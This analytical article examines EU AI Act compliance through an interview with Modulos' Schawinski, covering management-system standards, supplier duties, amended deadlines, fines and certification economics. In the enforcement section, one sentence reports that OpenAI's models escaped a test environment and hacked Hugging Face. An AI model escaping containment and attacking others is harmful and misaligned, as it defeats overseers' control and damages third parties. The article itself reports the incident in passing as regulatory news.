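Schawinski recommended ISO/IEC 42001 for building the management system and compared it to ISO 27001, the information security standard. Certification takes two audits, one after the company sets up its system and another after it has run the system for a while. He expected yearly reviews after that, though in 2024 the standard was so new that nobody had reached one.

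Asked whether the certificate would be enough for the AI Act, Schawinski said, "That's a political question that doesn't have an answer today." The reply was candid for someone who sells software for getting certified, and it was accurate, because a standard creates a presumption of conformity under the Act only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The European standards bodies wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system in Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with that article. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission's decision on the standard took effect on 14 October 2026. Modulos says that following EN 18286 has given a presumption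 of conformity with Article 17(1) since that date. But the presumption in Article 40(1) of the Act covers the system requirements and the rules for general-purpose models, and Article 17 belongs to neither group. A provider that wants to rely on the presumption should check what the Commission's decision covers.

Modulos has been inconsistent about how much ISO/IEC 42001 helps. In a primer from earlier in 2026, it put the overlap with the Act at about 50% of controls (the specific measures a company puts in place) and said that a company with the standard had already dealt with roughly half of the Act's technical requirements. By November it said on its product page that the two "share no system-level controls, so you need both." These claims can both be true if all the shared controls apply to the organisation as a whole, but then "technical requirements" was the wrong phrase.

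The November version is closer to the Act. An auditor can certify that a company has a sound process for checking training data without establishing that the data behind a particular CV ranker represents the people it will rank. Modulos' compliance guide is probably right that an ISO/IEC 42001 system is an efficient source of evidence for Article 17. But a company starting now, mainly to sell a high-risk system in the EU, would do better to begin with EN 18286 and add the ISO certificate if customers want it. EN 18286 also covers the management system, so it cannot show that any one product meets Articles 9 to 15.

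### Products built on someone else's model

Schawinski warned companies against building on a model they know nothing about. He said that blaming the model's supplier would not be much of a defence if the product caused harm. A company that licenses the finished product also takes on some responsibility.

This is broadly right for a high-risk system. The provider is responsible for the whole system, including parts it did not make. Compensation for people harmed falls under other laws, chiefly the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

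The AI Act also helps the builder get information from suppliers. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, explain known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The 2026 amendment made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. A company planning a recruitment product should therefore read the supplier's terms before it starts building, because a ban on high-risk use may leave it without the documents it needs.

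Schawinski expected the makers of general-purpose models to publish "a very detailed model card" by August 2025, covering the training data, the training method and the safeguards. The Act instead requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give separate information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only the summary has to be public. Developers of models with systemic risk, which is presumed above 10^25 computing operations in training, have further duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

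Schawinski was right to wonder how detailed the disclosures about training data would be. He had read the Act as requiring enough detail for copyright holders to enforce their rights. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, developers list the main data collections and the largest websites they scraped, but not every work. A newspaper may therefore learn that its site was a major source, but a novelist probably can't tell whether a particular book was in the training data. For a bank choosing a model, the information developers must give to companies that build on their models matters more than the public summary. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to provide that information.

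Schawinski also thought some developers might decline to make the disclosures and declare their models "not for use in the EU". Meta had done something similar days before the interview, in September 2024, when it released its Llama 3.2 models under a licence that barred companies based in the EU from using the versions that can process images. Meta blamed regulatory uncertainty, but its main complaint was about data protection law, not the AI Act's disclosure rules. Developers did not leave the EU in large numbers when those rules began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign but stayed in the European market.

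## Deadlines, fines and the case for complying early

When Gade asked for the timeline at the end of the Fiddler interview, Schawinski said that companies had until the end of January 2025 to get rid of prohibited systems and train their staff. Developers of large language models had ten months to disclose what was in them, and "all high risk systems" had 22 months to complete the process for being on the EU market. Counted from the start of October 2024, the ten- and 22-month periods end in August 2025 and August 2026.

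| Duty | Schawinski's date | Original Act | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw prohibited systems | End of January 2025 | 2 February 2025 | Same, plus a new ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Train staff | End of January 2025 | 2 February 2025 | Same date, but a weaker duty |
| Disclosures about general-purpose models | August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
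| High-risk systems, Annex I | August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Schawinski gave every deadline correctly to within a few days, except the one for Annex I. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products always had a year longer than he said.

His list also left out the transparency duties, which probably affect more companies than the high-risk rules do. These began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. They cover chatbots and require anyone who publishes a deepfake to label it. The 2026 amendment kept this date, except that providers of generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add marks that software can detect.

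### Why the high-risk dates moved

The European Parliament and Council say compliance has been harder than they expected because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, had made the same complaint in February 2026, arguing in *AI omnibus* (2026) that without this infrastructure "compliance is not realistically possible".

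Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, puts more of the blame on national governments. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she argues that standards are voluntary and a company can show compliance in other ways, but the law cannot work without authorities to enforce it. She is right about the law, but whether missing authorities or missing standards hurt a company more depends on its product. A maker of emotion recognition software may need a notified body, and cannot use one that its government has not yet authorised. The Lyon supplier from the earlier examples assesses its own CV ranker, so the missing standards would have hurt it more, because it would have had to work out alone what "sufficiently representative" data means.

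The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those the fixed start dates. The Commission still has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring systems after sale, only three months before the Annex III rules apply.

### The training duty

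Schawinski told companies that they would have to "demonstrate that your workforce is trained" to use AI as their jobs require. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any individual's level. Parliament and the Council explain that a strict duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

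The old version already required only best efforts, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, overstates the change a little when it describes it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. But an employer's notes on who received what training, and why it suited their work, now matter more than test scores. Training still has to fit the context, so a general introduction to chatbots would do little for recruiters who rely on a CV ranker.

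### Systems already on the market

Schawinski's "all high risk systems" was too broad in another way, because the Act has never required every existing system to go through the process by the deadline. The amended Article 111 (in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) exempts a high-risk system if at least one unit was on the market before the rules apply, unless the system's design later changes significantly. If the Lyon supplier lawfully sells its first copy of the CV ranker in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version in 2028 without a conformity assessment.

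Software rarely stays the same for long, though. Replacing the underlying model or adding video scoring would probably count as a significant change, while routine retraining is harder to judge. A supplier that avoided all such changes would soon have an outdated product. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. The bans in Article 5 apply to old and new systems alike.

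The exemption weakens the case for complying early, because it rewards a supplier for launching before the deadline, whether or not the product meets the requirements. Buyers may partly offset this incentive. An employer choosing a CV ranker in 2028 could reasonably prefer one with a CE mark to an older one that was never required to have one.

### How long the work takes

Schawinski gave no estimate of the work involved, but his company did. Modulos' *352 Days to Compliance* (2025), an unsigned post of 14 August 2025, divides the work for a high-risk system into four stages:

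- inventory and gap analysis: 4 to 8 weeks
- technical changes: 12 to 20 weeks
- documentation: 8 to 12 weeks
- conformity assessment: 8 to 16 weeks

These add up to 32 to 56 weeks, the total Modulos gave. But Modulos also described the documentation as "parallel but dependent", meaning people could write it during other work. If it overlapped completely with the technical changes, the total would be 24 to 44 weeks.

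The difference mattered in August 2025, when the deadline was 352 days, or about 50 weeks, away. A slow company would miss it at 56 weeks but meet it at 44, with six weeks to spare. The actual time is probably between the two, because a company can't finish describing a logging system before its engineers have designed it.

Modulos then claimed that tools like its own could shorten the work to 24 to 40 weeks, mainly by letting companies write the documentation while the engineering is under way. That is largely the overlap it had left out of its total. Compared with 24 to 44 weeks, the software saves nothing at the lower end and four weeks at the upper end.

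Modulos gave no source for the length of any stage. It included time to find a notified body for Annex III systems, though most of them do not need one. It addressed the warning to deployers as well, who do not carry out conformity assessments. The Lyon supplier could probably finish the last stage faster. But Modulos added eight weeks for older systems, and it based its range on everything going well.

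"Every week of delay now is a week you can't recover in 2026," Modulos wrote. The amendment then gave providers of Annex III systems another 16 months, which is longer than the slowest schedule in the post. A company that ignored the warning lost nothing with respect to this deadline. It could also start with a European standard for quality management and draft guidelines on classification, neither of which was finished in August 2025. A company that had started early still benefited somewhat, because it needed the inventory anyway to check for prohibited systems.

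In early December 2026, the new Annex III deadline is about 360 days away, so the same calculation applies again. Modulos now warns in its primer that buying and setting up governance software takes 12 to 18 months, and that a company that starts in early 2027 is unlikely to be ready by December. It also promises that "There will be no further extensions." Nobody can promise that, since Parliament and the Council could amend the Act again, and last time their changes came into force six days before the deadline. But a provider that wrongly counts on a second delay may have a new product it cannot legally sell. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, also advises companies not to slow down. Lawyers earn money from compliance too, but the advice is sound for a provider that has not begun.

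Schawinski himself appears to have said nothing in public about the delay.

### What a breach can cost

Schawinski warned that anyone found running a prohibited system faced "a 7 percent of global turnover fine". That is the maximum. The current Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties*, sets each maximum fine as a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The amendment added a category for small mid-caps, which are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 staff. The lower amount applies to them too, except for prohibited practices.

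| Company | Prohibited practice (€35 million or 7%) | Most other listed breaches (€15 million or 3%) | False information to authorities (€7.5 million or 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, turnover €600 million | €42 million | €18 million | €7.5 million |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Small firm, turnover €40 million | €2.8 million | €1.2 million | €0.4 million |

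The small mid-cap has two and a half times the turnover of the small firm, but its ceiling for a prohibited practice is more than twelve times as high and equals 35% of its turnover. A fast-growing company that sells anything close to emotion recognition should check the bans again before it outgrows the small-company limits. (Modulos' primer gives the percentage for false information as 1.5%, which is wrong.)

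A fine was also further away than Schawinski suggested when he said there was "almost no time left". The bans applied from February 2025, but the Act's penalties chapter did not apply until 2 August 2025, according to Article 113 as given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission says that its AI Office and the national authorities start enforcement a year after that. Companies were still right to withdraw prohibited systems by February 2025, because using them was illegal from then on.

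No authority appears to have fined anyone under the Act by early December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), from mid-October, is about AI laboratories, not the ordinary software firms and employers that Schawinski advises. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. According to the same report, it was unclear whether the Act applied when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

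Most companies will deal with a national authority instead, and the Commission concedes that enforcement depends on governments appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources. A company that has removed its prohibited systems and labels its chatbots probably faces little risk of a fine for now. An order to withdraw a product could do more damage than a fine. If the small firm in the table earned half of its €40 million annual revenue from one high-risk product, six months off the market would cost it about €10 million in sales, over eight times its maximum fine of €1.2 million.

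### One European law or many American ones

When Gade asked whether the Act would hold companies back, Schawinski said the usual complaint, that the US invents and the EU regulates, was "slightly unfair". He argued that Europe had clear rules and timelines, while the American approach was "piecemeal" and "haphazard". President Biden had issued an executive order, and states were writing their own laws. US federal agencies were already taking companies to court, while Europeans still had 22 months to prepare.

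The comparison was uneven even then. He may have had in mind the five cases about deceptive uses of AI that the Federal Trade Commission announced in late September 2024. The agency brought those cases under existing consumer protection law, and European authorities were also applying existing law to AI. Italy's data protection authority, for example, had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. A company in Europe could therefore still face enforcement during the 22 months before the new law applied.

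His point about timelines has aged badly. A company that planned for August 2026 could not be certain of its deadline until late July. Schweizer Monat's headline for his conversation with Hensch described an "arms race" in AI regulation between the US, China and the EU. That does not fit the following years well either, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and the EU postponed its strictest rules.

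The patchwork argument is stronger. A supplier of hiring software can prepare one technical file for 27 countries, whereas in the US it may have to follow different rules from state to state. This advantage will shrink if national authorities interpret the Act differently, a risk that Parliament and the Council mention in the amendment.

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, is much less impressed with the Act. He called it a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT, according to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026). He is only partly right about the timing, since lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. Clegg also said that Europe's problem is a lack of capital and a fragmented market. An EU-wide law might reduce the fragmentation but cannot supply the capital,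 so clear rules alone would not make Europe a good place to build an AI company.

Switzerland, Schawinski's home country, has chosen not to copy the Act. The University of St. Gallen's *AI regulation* (2024), an interview with the legal scholars Isabelle Wildhaber and Melinda Lohmann, opens with the question of whether Switzerland needs an AI law or rules for particular sectors. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided mainly on sector rules, partly to keep the country attractive for innovation.

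### Certification as a selling point

Schawinski said that start-ups were scared of the cost of the Act, and that some American ones were thinking of avoiding the EU market. He told them to see it "the other way around". He said certification was a "quality signal" to buyers, as it already was in information security. The sooner a company was certified, he said, the greater its advantage over competitors that weren't.

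His evidence was that several large technology companies had told suppliers to get ISO/IEC 42001 certification "ASAP or be dropped". He did not name them and had a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible, because Microsoft began asking some suppliers of AI systems for ISO/IEC 42001 through its supplier programme around that time. A buyer that large can matter a great deal to its suppliers, but Microsoft's request doesn't show that an average European employer asks for the certificate.

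The comparison with information security only partly supports his argument. Security certificates helped the first software companies that had them stand out, but they became a condition for bidding once large buyers expected them from everyone. If the same happens with ISO/IEC 42001, the advantage will last a few years at most, and after that the certificate will mainly keep a supplier from losing sales.

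Whether complying early pays also depends on the cost. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues at the think tank CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the Act, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. They worked from the Commission's proposal, and small companies may now use a simpler system, so the real cost could be lower. At those prices, a supplier that earns €50,000 on each contract would need four to seven extra contracts to pay for the set-up, and one or two more every year for the upkeep.

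The Lyon supplier will need such a system for its CV ranker anyway, unless it relies on the exemption for existing products. Starting early only brings the expense forward, though the supplier may have to redo some of the work when the final guidelines appear. One large customer could justify starting early. A company that makes only spam filters has no such duty, so it would be paying for the certificate purely to win sales. It should ask its main customers whether they want one before it hires an auditor.

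Those sales would not show that the Act is good for business. A buyer in Toronto with no link to the EU can ask for ISO/IEC 42001, and a supplier can win the contract by meeting it even if Clegg is right about the Act. Modulos says its own platform met the standard in 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied.
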